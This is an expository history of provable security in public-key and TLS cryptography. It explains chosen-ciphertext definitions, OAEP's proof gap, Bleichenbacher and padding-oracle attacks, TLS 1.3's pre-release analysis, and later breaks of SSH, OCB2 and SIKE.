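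Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, raise a different objection to chosen-ciphertext security. They ask why an adversary that can use the decryption machine would be unable to use it on the one ciphertext it cares about. They answer that this situation effectively arises in protocols that set up a session key, and that one shouldn't take the game too literally anyway. They regard chosen-ciphertext security as the right requirement for a general-purpose tool, which other people will build into protocols that its designer has never seen.

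### Two goals and three attacks

By the late 1990s cryptographers had several competing definitions of security. Following a suggestion by Moni Naor, Bellare and colleagues arranged them in a grid by the adversary's goal and the attack model. The table shows who introduced each combination.

| Goal | Public key only | Decryptions before the target | Decryptions before and after the target |
|---|---|---|---|
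| Tell two messages apart | Goldwasser and Micali | Naor and Yung | Rackoff and Simon |
| Make a related ciphertext | Dolev and colleagues | Dolev and colleagues | Dolev and colleagues |

For every pair of definitions, Bellare and colleagues either proved that any scheme meeting one also meets the other, or constructed a scheme that meets one and fails the other. Non-malleability implies that the adversary can't tell two messages apart. An adversary who could tell whether Alice had bid 20 or 30 could use the public key to encrypt a slightly lower bid, which is the kind of related ciphertext that non-malleability rules out.

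The converse holds only under the strongest attack. Suppose an adversary can lower any encrypted bid by 10 percent. It names the messages 20 and 30, lowers the bid in the target ciphertext, and asks for the result to be decrypted, which the rules allow because the new ciphertext isn't the target. An answer of 18 means the target contains 20, and 27 means it contains 30. The adversary wins the game, so a scheme secure in the full game must be non-malleable. In a lunchtime attack the adversary can still alter the ciphertext but can no longer have it decrypted, so the argument fails.

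A scheme can resist lunchtime attacks and still let anyone alter its ciphertexts. If we add to every ciphertext of such a scheme one extra bit that the receiver ignores, the scheme still resists lunchtime attacks, but anyone can flip that bit to get a different ciphertext of the same message. In the coin-flipping protocol, Bob can then copy Alice's bit by sending her ciphertext with the extra bit flipped, even if the judge rejects exact duplicates.

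Bellare and colleagues took these results as support for the strongest attack model, since security in the full game implies security under the other five definitions. They proposed that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should mean this version from then on. The agreement between the two goals is better evidence than the earlier agreement among three definitions of secrecy, because Micali, Rackoff and Sloan had to adjust some of those definitions to obtain it. Non-malleability began with a different worry, tampering, and Bellare and colleagues' simpler formulation is equivalent to the original. But here too, agreement can't show that the access the definitions give the attacker is realistic.

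Cryptographers originally trusted the two-message game because it is equivalent to semantic security, but Goldwasser and Micali had proved this only for eavesdroppers. Bellare and colleagues found in 1998 that nobody seemed to have defined semantic security for chosen-ciphertext attacks, though they expected and hoped that the equivalence would hold there too. The grid could also have been finer. Phan and Pointcheval (2004), in *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, proved that decryption requests made before the target arrives can't replace requests made afterwards, or vice versa, so counting each kind separately gives a much longer list of distinct definitions.

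### Cramer and Shoup's practical scheme

The schemes of 1990 and 1991 relied on general zero-knowledge proofs, which were far too slow for everyday use. Designers of practical schemes continued to work without security proofs. *A Practical Public Key Cryptosystem Provably Secure against Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (Cramer and Shoup, 1998) lists several schemes that their designers only conjectured to be secure. One of them, by Ivan Damgård, is insecure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, and Frankel and Yung had broken another, by Lim and Lee.

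Cramer and Shoup started from ElGamal encryption, which works in a group, here a set of q elements that can be multiplied and divided, where q is a large prime. The receiver chooses a secret number z and publishes an element g and h = gᶻ. To encrypt m, the sender picks a random r and sends gʳ and hʳ × m. The receiver raises gʳ to the power z, which gives hʳ, and divides by it to get m. The scheme is semantically secure under a standard assumption, but an adversary can break it with a single decryption request. The adversary multiplies the second part of the ciphertext by g, requests the decryption of the result, receives g × m, and divides by g to get m.

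Their remedy was a tag that only the receiver can check. The receiver publishes two elements, g₁ and g₂, and h = g₁ᶻ. The receiver also chooses four more secret numbers, a, b, s and t, and publishes c = g₁ᵃ × g₂ᵇ and d = g₁ˢ × g₂ᵗ. The ciphertext has four parts:

- u₁ = g₁ʳ and u₂ = g₂ʳ, which carry the random number r,
- e = hʳ × m, which carries the message,
- v = cʳ × dʳʷ, the tag, where w is a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the other three parts.

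The sender computes the tag v from r. The receiver doesn't know r but can compute the same value as u₁ᵃ⁺ˢʷ × u₂ᵇ⁺ᵗʷ, and rejects the ciphertext if the result doesn't match v. If an adversary multiplies e by g₁, as in the attack on ElGamal, the fingerprint w changes and the old tag no longer matches.

The adversary might instead submit a ciphertext in which u₁ and u₂ come from different random numbers, hoping to learn something about the secret key from the answer. The public values c and d give two equations for the four secret numbers, which leaves q² equally likely possibilities. The receiver accepts the bad ciphertext only if the secret numbers also satisfy a third equation, which only q of those possibilities do. So the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/q, and the adversary can't make enough further attempts to improve its chances noticeably.

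The assumption is that nobody can efficiently tell whether u₁ and u₂ contain the same r or two unrelated numbers. In the reduction, the wrapper receives g₁, g₂, u₁ and u₂ and must decide which. It chooses the secret numbers itself, so it can answer every decryption request, and it builds the target from u₁ and u₂. If they contain the same r, the target is an ordinary ciphertext and the adversary wins as often as it would in a real attack. If they don't, the element that hides the message is random to the adversary, as in a one-time pad, and the adversary can only guess. The wrapper can therefore distinguish the two cases by how often the adversary wins.

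According to Dwork and Naor, the method requires about twice as much computation as the best schemes that resist only eavesdroppers. *Universal Hash Proofs and a Paradigm for Adaptive Chosen Ciphertext* later extended the method to other assumptions, including the difficulty of telling squares from non-squares, which Goldwasser and Micali had used in 1982.

### OAEP and the missing step in its proof

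Industry chose a different scheme. In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway had introduced OAEP, a way of preparing a message before applying a trapdoor function f such as RSA. It uses two hash functions, G and H:

1. The sender adds a block of zeros to the message and picks a random string r.
2. She adds G(r) to the padded message bit by bit, which gives s.
3. She adds H(s) to r bit by bit, which gives t.
4. She joins s and t and applies f.

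The receiver reverses these steps and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing. Bellare and Rogaway analysed OAEP in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a truly random function that everyone can consult. Cramer and Shoup called such proofs heuristic, since an attack might still break the scheme without exploiting any weakness in the hash function. But OAEP was fast and its ciphertexts were short. Combined with RSA encryption, it became the industry standard, and the company RSA hurried to adopt it after Daniel Bleichenbacher's attack on web encryption in 1998.

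In *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), Shoup pointed out that nobody had published a complete proof that OAEP is secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. Bellare and Rogaway had proved that OAEP is plaintext aware, meaning roughly that nobody can create a valid ciphertext without knowing the message in it, and had asserted without proof that this gives chosen-ciphertext security. In 1998, Bellare and colleagues defined a stronger form of plaintext awareness and proved that it does imply chosen-ciphertext security, but nobody had proved that OAEP has this stronger form.

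The missing step concerns ciphertexts that an adversary derives from the target. The wrapper in the original argument answers decryption requests by searching the adversary's queries to G and H. Someone who builds a ciphertext from scratch has to query G at r, so the wrapper can find the message. An adversary who starts from the target can reuse its r without knowing it, and so without querying G there. He flips some message bits inside s and adjusts t to keep r the same. The zeros stay in place, so the receiver accepts the ciphertext and decrypts it to the original message with those bits flipped.

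To do this, the adversary has to change s and t while they are hidden inside f, and a function can be hard to invert and still permit that. Shoup constructed an artificial setting in which such functions exist and OAEP is malleable. So no proof that uses f and the adversary only as black boxes can succeed, and all the earlier arguments were of that type. Those arguments established security only against lunchtime attacks, in which the adversary loses access to decryptions before it receives the target ciphertext.

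None of this led to an attack on OAEP with RSA. Shoup proved the combination secure for the public exponent 3, and *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004) gives a proof for RSA in general. Both results are in the random oracle model and depend on RSA's particular algebra, so in Shoup's view the standard was secure by accident. He also warned that the general proof gives little assurance at realistic key sizes because its reduction is very inefficient. Using an attack on the scheme to invert RSA might take so much computation that the attack could exist even if 1,024-bit RSA were as hard to invert as people believe. He offered a modified scheme, OAEP+, with a complete proof and nearly the same running time.

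### Which part of the definition changed

Goldwasser and Micali's theorem was still true. Their definition covered any method an eavesdropper might use, but not an adversary with other kinds of access. The cryptographers who strengthened the definition kept the two-message test and changed the attack model. They had to work out what access attackers would have in practice, because this couldn't be derived from the proofs for the old definition.

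Cryptographers strengthened the definition mostly by reasoning about how people would use encryption. Goldwasser and Micali had noted in 1982 that their definition left out chosen-ciphertext attacks, and Rackoff and Simon described the strongest form seven years before Bleichenbacher carried out such an attack on a widely used standard. So the failures that prompted the new definition were mainly theoretical, in schemes like Rabin's. Bleichenbacher's attack later persuaded industry to switch.

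The stronger definition has needed scrutiny too. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians and longtime critics of how cryptographers use security proofs, collect examples in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019). In 2001 James Manger broke a version of RSA with OAEP by observing how long the receiver took to reject a ciphertext, or which error message came back. In the game that defines security, the attacker learns only that the ciphertext was rejected. In 2009, eighteen years after Rackoff and Simon's work, Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz reported several discrepancies in the definition of chosen-ciphertext security, which cryptographers had thought was settled.

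## Internet encryption: from repairing TLS to proving it first

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects traffic between web browsers and servers. In an opening exchange called the handshake, the two agree on secret keys, which they then use to encrypt and authenticate everything they send.

Netscape released the first version of TLS in 1995 under the name SSL. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took over the protocol, renamed it TLS and published version 1.0 in 1999. Version 1.1 followed in 2006 and version 1.2 in 2008. In those years the IETF's TLS working group mostly fixed the protocol after someone published an attack. For TLS 1.3, published in 2018, the same group instead invited researchers to analyse the drafts before release.

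### A million questions to a server

In the older versions, the browser could choose a random secret, encrypt it with the server's public RSA key and send it to the server. Both computers then derived their keys from this secret. Before encrypting, the browser put the secret into a format from an RSA standard called PKCS #1: a zero byte, a byte with the value 2, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another zero byte, and then the secret. If an SSL 3.0 server decrypted a message and didn't find this format, it sent back an error and closed the connection.

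Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that these error messages are enough to decrypt a recorded secret. Many people had considered chosen-ciphertext attacks a theoretical worry, because the usual game gives the adversary full decryptions. His attack needs only one bit of information about each ciphertext, namely whether it decrypts to a correctly formatted message.

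The attack uses the same property of RSA that let Alice's competitor lower her bid. Multiplying a ciphertext by the encryption of 5 multiplies the hidden number by 5, modulo N. Suppose N is 1003 and the server accepts only numbers from 200 to 299, which stand for the correctly formatted messages. The attacker has recorded a browser's ciphertext, so he knows the hidden number is in this range. He multiplies the ciphertext by the encryption of 5, and the server accepts the result. Five times the hidden number must then leave a remainder from 200 to 299 when divided by 1003, so the hidden number is between 241 and 260. If the server also accepts the number multiplied by 13, only 247 to 254 remain. More multipliers narrow the range to a single number.

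With a realistic N, a random number may have the right format only about once in 360,000 tries, so the attacker spends most of his queries getting the first few acceptances. After that, he can choose multipliers that are much more likely to succeed, and halving the range takes about eleven queries. For a 1,024-bit N, Bleichenbacher estimated a total of roughly 2²⁰ queries, or about a million. The attacker can't complete any of these handshakes because he doesn't know the secrets he is sending, but he only needs to learn whether the format was right, and the server's response has already revealed that.

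### The countermeasure and its failures

The working group added a countermeasure to TLS 1.0. A server that finds the wrong format replaces the secret with a random one and continues the handshake. The handshake fails later, just as it does when the format is right but the attacker doesn't know the secret.

The group could have replaced the format altogether, since by the time of TLS 1.1 a newer version of PKCS #1 offered OAEP, including a precaution against Manger's attack. It kept the old format for compatibility with earlier versions, according to the TLS 1.1 and 1.2 documents. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) suggests that the group presumably also had confidence in its countermeasure. That countermeasure works only if every programmer hides every difference between the two cases, and the TLS 1.2 document warned implementers about leaks through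 timing and log files. Bleichenbacher had already described how an attacker could use a server's response time in place of an error message.

Programmers did not manage to hide every difference. In 2014 Christopher Meyer and colleagues found new versions of the attack against several TLS implementations. In 2016 an attack called DROWN used servers that still supported SSL 2, a version from the 1990s, to break connections that used newer versions. Two years later, a survey of roughly 150,000 popular websites found that about 3.5 percent still supported SSL 2.

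The original flaw resurfaced in 2017 under the name ROBOT. In *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) carried out the first large-scale search for it and found that it affected almost a third of the 100 most popular domains. Young (2018), in a talk of the same title, reported that the team had found it in ten vendors' products and had signed a message with Facebook's private key. They could sign as well as decrypt because RSA uses the same calculation for both. Böck and colleagues recommended that TLS stop using RSA encryption to exchange keys.

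The history of ROBOT is strong evidence against this kind of repair. The countermeasure had been in the standard for 18 years, and companies with large security teams still implemented it incorrectly. But these mistakes don't show that the countermeasure was unsound in principle.

### Padding attacks on the rest of the traffic

The encryption of data sent after the handshake had a similar problem. The sender computed an authentication tag from the message and a secret key, added padding to fill a whole number of blocks, and encrypted everything block by block in a mode called CBC. The receiver decrypted the data, checked the padding and then checked the tag.

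Flipping a bit in one CBC ciphertext block flips the same bit in the next block of the decrypted message. Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 how to exploit this if the attacker can tell a padding error from a tag error. The attacker takes the block before the one he wants to read and tries up to 256 values for its last byte until the padding check succeeds. He then knows the last byte of the altered message and can work out the original byte from his change. He repeats this for the other bytes.

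For TLS 1.1, the working group asked programmers to make both kinds of error take about the same time. The group knew that a small difference remained but didn't believe anyone could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in an attack they called Lucky Thirteen. The definitive repair took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) reports that the first attempt to make the running time constant introduced an even worse vulnerability. POODLE, an attack from 2014, bypassed the repairs. The attacker disrupts connections until the browser and server fall back to SSL 3.0, in which most of the padding can have any value, so the receiver can't check it.

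Some repairs moved users from one weakness to another. In 2011 an attack called BEAST exploited the way TLS 1.0 used CBC, building on a weakness Rogaway had described in 1995. Many websites responded by switching to RC4, a stream cipher. Cryptographers had known for about a decade that RC4's output isn't quite random. In 2013 AlFardan and colleagues used these biases to recover login cookies, though their preferred method needed about 2³⁴ encryptions of the same cookie. Christina Garman, Paterson and van der Merwe then recovered passwords using between 2²⁴ and 2²⁸ encryptions, and the IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS in 2015.

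Van der Merwe judged that redesigning the combination of tag, padding and encryption early on would have taken less effort overall. The people who ran and maintained TLS repeatedly wanted to see a working attack before replacing a weak design.

### Why secrecy and authenticity need a joint definition

Vaudenay's attack works because the receiver has to decrypt a message and look at its padding before checking the tag. If the sender computes the tag from the ciphertext instead, the receiver can reject an altered ciphertext without decrypting it. The order of encryption and tagging therefore matters, but until 2000 cryptographers had no definition of what combining them was supposed to achieve.

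They did have separate definitions of what it means for shared-key encryption to keep a message secret and what it means for a tag to show that a message is authentic. Rogaway thinks nobody noticed anything was missing, because people assumed that anyone who wanted both properties could simply encrypt the message and tag it.

To see why this fails, suppose a tag is very hard to forge but includes a copy of the message's first letter. The tag still meets its definition, which doesn't require it to hide anything. But if the sender puts it next to the ciphertext, anyone can read the first letter, however good the encryption is.

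Authenticated encryption is encryption that provides both properties at once. In the version of the definition that Rogaway presents, the sender uses a new number, called a nonce, for each message. The adversary chooses messages and nonces, never using a nonce twice, and can enter either of two contests:

- **Privacy.** The adversary receives either real ciphertexts of its messages or random strings of the same length, and has to say which. Its score is its advantage.
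- **Authenticity.** The adversary receives real ciphertexts and has to produce a new one that the receiver accepts. Its score is the probability that it succeeds.

Shortly after the first definitions appeared, Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provided both properties with nearly as little computation as secrecy alone. Others could use the definition to check whether the scheme was correct. The US National Security Agency then released a scheme for the same purpose, Dual Counter Mode, which Rogaway broke in less than a day. Under the definition, a single new ciphertext that the receiver accepts is a successful forgery, even if it decrypts to nonsense and the attacker never learns a secret. Rogaway observes that the first person to define a complicated goal usually also breaks the existing schemes for it easily.

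The agency presumably had its own skilled codebreakers, so it is harder to attribute the quick break to Rogaway's skill alone. But outsiders don't know who had reviewed the scheme, or how carefully.

The definition doesn't fully rule out padding attacks either. In Rogaway's game, decryption returns either the message or a single symbol that means "rejected", so the adversary never sees two kinds of error. A scheme built in the old TLS order might meet the definition and still leak information through a server's response time. In practice, designers reduced the problem when they began to treat secrecy and authenticity as one task. One result, AES-GCM, has no padding for an attacker to test. TLS 1.2 offered it in 2008, but browsers came to prefer such schemes only after the long series of attacks on CBC and RC4.

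### Analysing TLS 1.3 before release

Paterson and van der Merwe describe the process for TLS 1.2 and earlier as "design-release-break-patch" and the process for TLS 1.3 as "design-break-fix-release". The working group began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014, partly because of attacks on earlier versions and partly to make connections start faster.

The failed repair of a 2009 flaw shows why the group needed broader analysis. Ray and Dispensa found that an attacker could open a connection to a server and then splice in an honest user's handshake, so that the server treated the attacker's data as the user's. Martin Rex rediscovered the flaw a few months later. The IETF published an extension that tied the two handshakes together, but in 2014 the Triple Handshake attack got around it by combining several kinds of handshake. Researchers had by then published several security proofs for TLS handshakes,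 but none fully covered how the different kinds interact.

The early drafts of TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange, CBC mode, RC4, data compression and the renegotiation of existing connections. Attackers had already shown that these features were dangerous, so the working group didn't need new theory to decide to remove them.

TLS 1.3 is also easier to analyse because it encrypts the handshake and the data with separate keys. In the usual security game for key exchange, the adversary watches a handshake, receives either the real key or a random one, and has to say which. TLS 1.2 encrypts the last messages of the handshake with the same keys that later protect the data, so the adversary can test the key on one of those messages. This doesn't help anyone read a user's data, but it means that TLS 1.2 fails the standard definition of security. In 2012 Tibor Jager and colleagues had to introduce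 a definition that covers the handshake and the data encryption together. With TLS 1.3, researchers could analyse the two parts separately. Benjamin Dowling and colleagues did so for an early draft and showed that the data encryption can safely use the keys that the handshake establishes.

From the seventh draft, the group based much of the handshake on OPTLS, a protocol that Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee had designed and analysed. Krawczyk and Wee had assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie–Hellman key, which real certificates rarely do. The group first let servers sign such a long-term key with their ordinary signing keys. But an attacker who gained access to the signing key just once could then have signed a key of his own and impersonated the server for a long time. The group therefore decided that the server must also sign data from the current session, which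 requires a new signature for every handshake.

Analysts also found a flaw that the group might otherwise have released. In 2016 Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol's design while treating the encryption itself as unbreakable. The draft met its goals. But when they added a feature proposed for the next draft, which let a server check a client's identity after the handshake, they found that an attacker could impersonate the client. The group included a fix in the eleventh draft. At about the same time, Xinyu Li and colleagues proved the tenth draft secure in a different model. They didn't find the attack, presumably because the feature wasn't officially part of that draft.

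Some findings led to warnings instead of repairs. In TLS 1.3, a browser that has connected to a server before can send data in its very first message. An attacker can record this message and send it again, so a shop might process the same order twice. The group accepted this risk to make connections faster. After Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described how an attacker could replay an authenticated client's data, the group added warnings. Large changes to the drafts made many analyses outdated within months, so researchers had to repeat much of the work.

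Van der Merwe took part in this process, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. But the flaw in client authentication is good evidence for her view, because researchers found it and the group fixed it before anyone depended on the feature.

### Keeping the proofs up to date

In July 2026 the IETF published the document by Salz and Aviram as a best current practice. Designers of new protocols that use TLS must now require TLS 1.3 by default and may allow TLS 1.2 only as an additional option. One reason Salz and Aviram give is that TLS 1.3 "has had comprehensive security proofs". They acknowledge that TLS 1.2 can also be secure, but only if administrators configure it carefully, for example by disabling most of its original key exchange methods, including RSA encryption.

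A proof applies only to the protocol as analysed, so it may no longer hold after any later change. In early 2024, the working group was about to approve an extension that lets computers use a certificate and a previously shared key together. Several members objected that nobody had formally analysed it, and the group had no policy on which changes needed analysis or what would count as adequate analysis.

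*Proposal* (Connolly, 2024), a message from one of the group's chairs to its mailing list, suggested a triage panel of volunteer experts. The panel would say whether a proposed change needed new analysis and how much work that would take, and the group would then decide whether the change was worth it. Connolly pointed out that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much analysis it needs. A minor convenience might require a completely new security model, while a large change might fit easily into existing proofs. She also noted that fewer researchers were watching now that the group was no longer developing a new version.

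The panel, known as FATT, soon became part of a dispute about protecting TLS from quantum computers, which could break the key exchange it uses now. ML-KEM is a newer method designed to withstand them. A hybrid exchange combines ML-KEM with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both, while a standalone exchange uses only ML-KEM. The working group is adding quantum-resistant methods only to TLS 1.3 and later versions.

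In June 2026 Nadim Kobeissi started a long thread on the group's mailing list about the robustness of the two options. In a reply titled *Re*, Lee (2026) quotes Rich Salz as saying that the group already marks the hybrid as recommended and standalone ML-KEM as not recommended. Lee agreed with this outcome but objected to how the group had reached it, and wanted formal analysis to be required before any recommendation.

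Such a requirement would settle only part of the dispute. An analysis can show that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its two parts does, and that the standalone version depends entirely on ML-KEM, but it can't show how likely someone is to break ML-KEM. To judge that, people still have to rely on skilled attackers having tried and failed, and attackers have had less time to try with ML-KEM than with the older methods.

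### What else had changed

The dates suggest that definitions alone don't explain the improvement. Rackoff and Simon described the strongest chosen-ciphertext attack in 1991, and authenticated encryption had a definition by 2000. Yet for many years the people who could have used these definitions had reasons not to, and in 2008 the working group still included the old RSA format and the old order of tagging before encrypting in TLS 1.2.

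Compatibility was one of those reasons. TLS 1.3 avoids many of the old attacks because the group was finally willing to remove the features they exploited. The attacks made this easier to justify. Van der Merwe notes that BEAST and CRIME (a 2012 attack on compression) came from hackers rather than academics, and that the two set off much of the research that followed.

Analysis had also become more practical. A 2008 proof for TLS covered only key exchange without authentication, and one from 2010 assumed stronger encryption than TLS used. By 2014 researchers had better models and programs such as Tamarin, which they could adapt when a draft changed. Van der Merwe thinks it was natural, without these tools, to release a protocol first and repair it later.

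Researchers had much the same incentives under both approaches, since either could get them published in leading venues. Before TLS 1.3, they mostly published attacks on protocols already in use. With TLS 1.3, they could also publish proofs that a draft was secure, or flaws they had found before the standard was final. The working group helped by holding workshops with them and making design choices that simplified their proofs.

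All these changes came at about the same time and in a single protocol, so no one can say how much each contributed. Removing old features probably explains most of TLS 1.3's resistance to the known attacks. The analyses deserve more of the credit for finding problems that nobody had yet exploited, such as the flaw in client authentication, but fixing those problems also required a group willing to change its draft.

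Servers that still support the older versions can also undermine the newer one. *ROBOT*, a set of slides on the attack, warns that Bleichenbacher's flaw might be a problem even for TLS 1.3, which doesn't use RSA encryption. If a company uses the same RSA key for an old server and a new one, an attacker may be able to use the old server to produce a signature and impersonate the new server.

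## Schemes that were proved secure and then broken

A scheme with a security proof can still be insecure for four main reasons. The definition of security can leave out something that real attackers see or do. The proof can contain a mistake. The hardness assumption can be false. The proof can also rely on an idealized component that nobody can build. Cryptographers have run into all four problems and repaired each one differently.

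### Measuring how long decryption takes

In the games that define secure encryption, the adversary submits a ciphertext and gets an answer, but doesn't learn how long the answer took. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker who measures this time can find a secret RSA key. Cryptographers use the term "side channel" for any leak through timing, power use or other physical behaviour that the definition leaves out.

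To decrypt a ciphertext c, the receiver's computer raises c to a secret power d. It usually does this by going through the binary digits of d from left to right. At each digit it squares its running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies the result by c. Suppose an attacker already knows that d begins with 10, so the result after two digits is c². At the third digit the computer squares this to get c⁴, then multiplies by c only if the digit is 1. On many computers this multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others, and the attacker can work out which ciphertexts would make it slow. He times the decryption of many ciphertexts. If those ciphertexts take longer on average than the rest, the computer must be doing the multiplication, so the digit is 1; otherwise it is 0. He then finds the next digit the same way.

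Kocher's remedy uses the same property of RSA that Alice's competitor used to underbid her. The receiver multiplies c by the encryption of a random number, decrypts the product, and divides out the random number. The attacker no longer knows which number the computer is working on, so he can't predict which steps will be slow. Programmers were slow to adopt this, and OpenSSL turned it on by default only in 2003, after David Brumley and Dan Boneh had extracted a web server's key over a local network.

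Theorists extended the definition too. In leakage-resilient cryptography, which took its name from a 2008 paper by Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak, the adversary also gets some information about the secret values each time the device computes with them. It can choose what to learn, up to a fixed number of bits. This covers timing, power use and leaks nobody has thought of. But a recording of a chip's power use can contain millions of measurements, and checking that they reveal less than the limit is hard. Engineers have mostly relied on code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, and on masking, which splits each secret bit into several random bits that add up to it. In 2003, Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner published a more modest definition that has had more practical use. Their adversary can read a limited number of wires in a circuit, and chip designers can check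 whether a masked circuit meets the definition.

### SSH and the packets that arrive in pieces

SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found a weakness in the way it encrypted its packets, suggested small changes, and proved the changed versions secure. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered text from SSH connections with an attack that also worked on one of the versions proved secure in 2002.

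The first four bytes of an SSH packet give its length, and SSH encrypts them with the rest of the packet. The server therefore decrypts the first block, reads the length, waits for that many bytes, and only then checks the authentication tag. An attacker can record an encrypted block he wants to read and send it to the server as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and reads its first four bytes as a length. The attacker then sends more data a little at a time until the server reports a bad tag. If it does so after 2,000 bytes, the four bytes encode the number 2,000. In CBC mode, the decrypted block also depends on the ciphertext block before it. The attacker knows both the block that came before it originally and the one that comes before it now, so he can correct for the difference and recover four bytes of the original text.

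A single attempt against OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH implementation, succeeded with probability only about 2⁻¹⁸, because the server closed the connection at once if the length was implausible. That is still far better than guessing four bytes, which succeeds with probability 2⁻³².

The attack worked because the security definition used in the 2002 proof left out some of the server's behavior, not because of a mistake in the proof. In the definition's game, the server received whole packets and returned either a message or a rejection, so the adversary couldn't deliver half a packet and watch the server wait. The real server, like those in the padding attacks on TLS, acted on decrypted data before checking the tag.

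In 2010 Paterson and Watson published a model in which the adversary delivers ciphertext in pieces of any size, and they proved that SSH is secure in this model when it uses a different mode, counter mode. OpenSSH had changed its settings to prefer counter mode the year before, so the attack changed practice more than the new definition did. But in 2016 Albrecht, Paterson and two colleagues applied this kind of model to the newer encryption options in OpenSSH.

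The earlier models of SSH still missed another attack because they treated the encrypted packets separately from the handshake. SSH numbers its packets, starting during the handshake, before encryption begins. In 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk showed that an attacker can insert a harmless extra message into the handshake and then delete the first encrypted packet. With some encryption options the numbers still match, so neither side notices.

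### A wrong proof in an international standard

OCB2 is an authenticated encryption scheme that Rogaway published in 2004 with a proof of security. It became an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found a forgery attack that always works and needs only one request to the sender.

The forgery is short enough to follow in full. Write E for the block cipher with its secret key, and + for adding bit by bit, so that anything added to itself cancels. From the nonce, the sender computes a secret value L and its multiples 2L, 4L and so on, which serve as masks. Write len for the number 128, the length of a full block. To encrypt two blocks, M₁ and M₂, the sender computes:

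- C₁ = 2L + E(2L + M₁)
- C₂ = M₂ + E(4L + len)

The last block may be shorter than the others, so the sender handles it differently, encrypting its length and adding the result to the block. A one-block message M therefore has the ciphertext M + E(2L + len) and the tag E(6L + M).

The attacker asks for the encryption of two blocks and chooses len as the first. The first ciphertext block is then C₁ = 2L + E(2L + len). He sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, C₁ + len, under the same nonce, with C₂ + M₂ as its tag. The receiver computes E(2L + len), which equals C₁ + 2L, and adds it to the ciphertext. C₁ cancels, leaving the message 2L + len. The correct tag for this message is E(6L + 2L + len). Since 6L + 2L = 4L, this is E(4L + len), which equals C₂ + M₂, so the receiver accepts a message that the sender never wrote.

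Rogaway's proof relied on a lemma about the masked block cipher. The lemma allows some blocks to be masked on both the input and output of E, and others only on the input, provided that nobody uses the same mask in both ways. The attacker uses the mask 2L in both ways. Rogaway applied the lemma without ruling this out, and nobody noticed for fourteen years.

The forged message looks like nonsense, but it still counts as a break under the definition of authenticated encryption. That rule turned out to be sensible. The message contains L, and within weeks Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had extended the attack to reading other messages. ISO removed OCB2 from the standard, but the definition did not have to change. The older and newer versions of OCB treat the last block differently and are not vulnerable to the attack.

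### SIKE and a false assumption

SIKE was a candidate for replacing the key exchange methods that quantum computers could break. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding them, and maps between curves that preserve this addition. Alice picks a secret map from a public starting curve and publishes the curve it leads to. Cryptographers believe finding such a map from the two curves alone is hard, even with a quantum computer.

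But to agree on a shared key, Alice and Bob each had to publish where their secret map sends certain points. The security proof therefore needed the stronger assumption that the map is hard to find even for someone who has those points. In July 2022, a few weeks after the US standards agency NIST had kept SIKE in its competition for another round, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed that this assumption was false. Using a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, they could check guesses about the secret map one piece at a time. For the smallest recommended key size, they found the key in about an hour on a single processor core.

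The reduction was still valid, but its premise was false. SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure, and nobody needed a new definition of security. The damage was small, partly because Google and Cloudflare's 2019 browser tests had combined SIKE with an older method in a hybrid exchange.

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), the Israeli cryptographer Oded Goldreich shares Katz and Lindell's preference for simple assumptions and warns against trusting an assumption because it resembles another that has held up. His example is factoring, which seems infeasible for whole numbers but is easy for polynomials. SIKE fits this warning well, since the simpler problem without the extra points has not been broken.

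### Random oracles

The proofs for many practical schemes, including OAEP, are in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as truly random, although a real hash function is a short public program. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that they proved secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

The construction, in simplified form, adds a rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer treats it as a computer program and checks whether the program gives the same outputs as the hash function. If it does, the signer reveals the secret key. No short program can reproduce a truly random function, so the rule never applies with a random oracle. With a real hash function, an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message and receive the secret key.

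Nobody would build such a scheme, which reassured many cryptographers for years. The three authors disagreed about what their result implied and wrote separate conclusions.

Much of the later argument was about the Fiat–Shamir method. In many proof systems, a prover convinces a verifier by answering random questions. Fiat and Shamir replaced each question with a hash of what the prover has sent so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. The method is sound if the hash function is modelled as a random oracle. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) write that all earlier counterexamples were protocols designed to fail. They attacked a standard protocol based on GKR, which lets someone prove the output of a long computation without making others repeat it.

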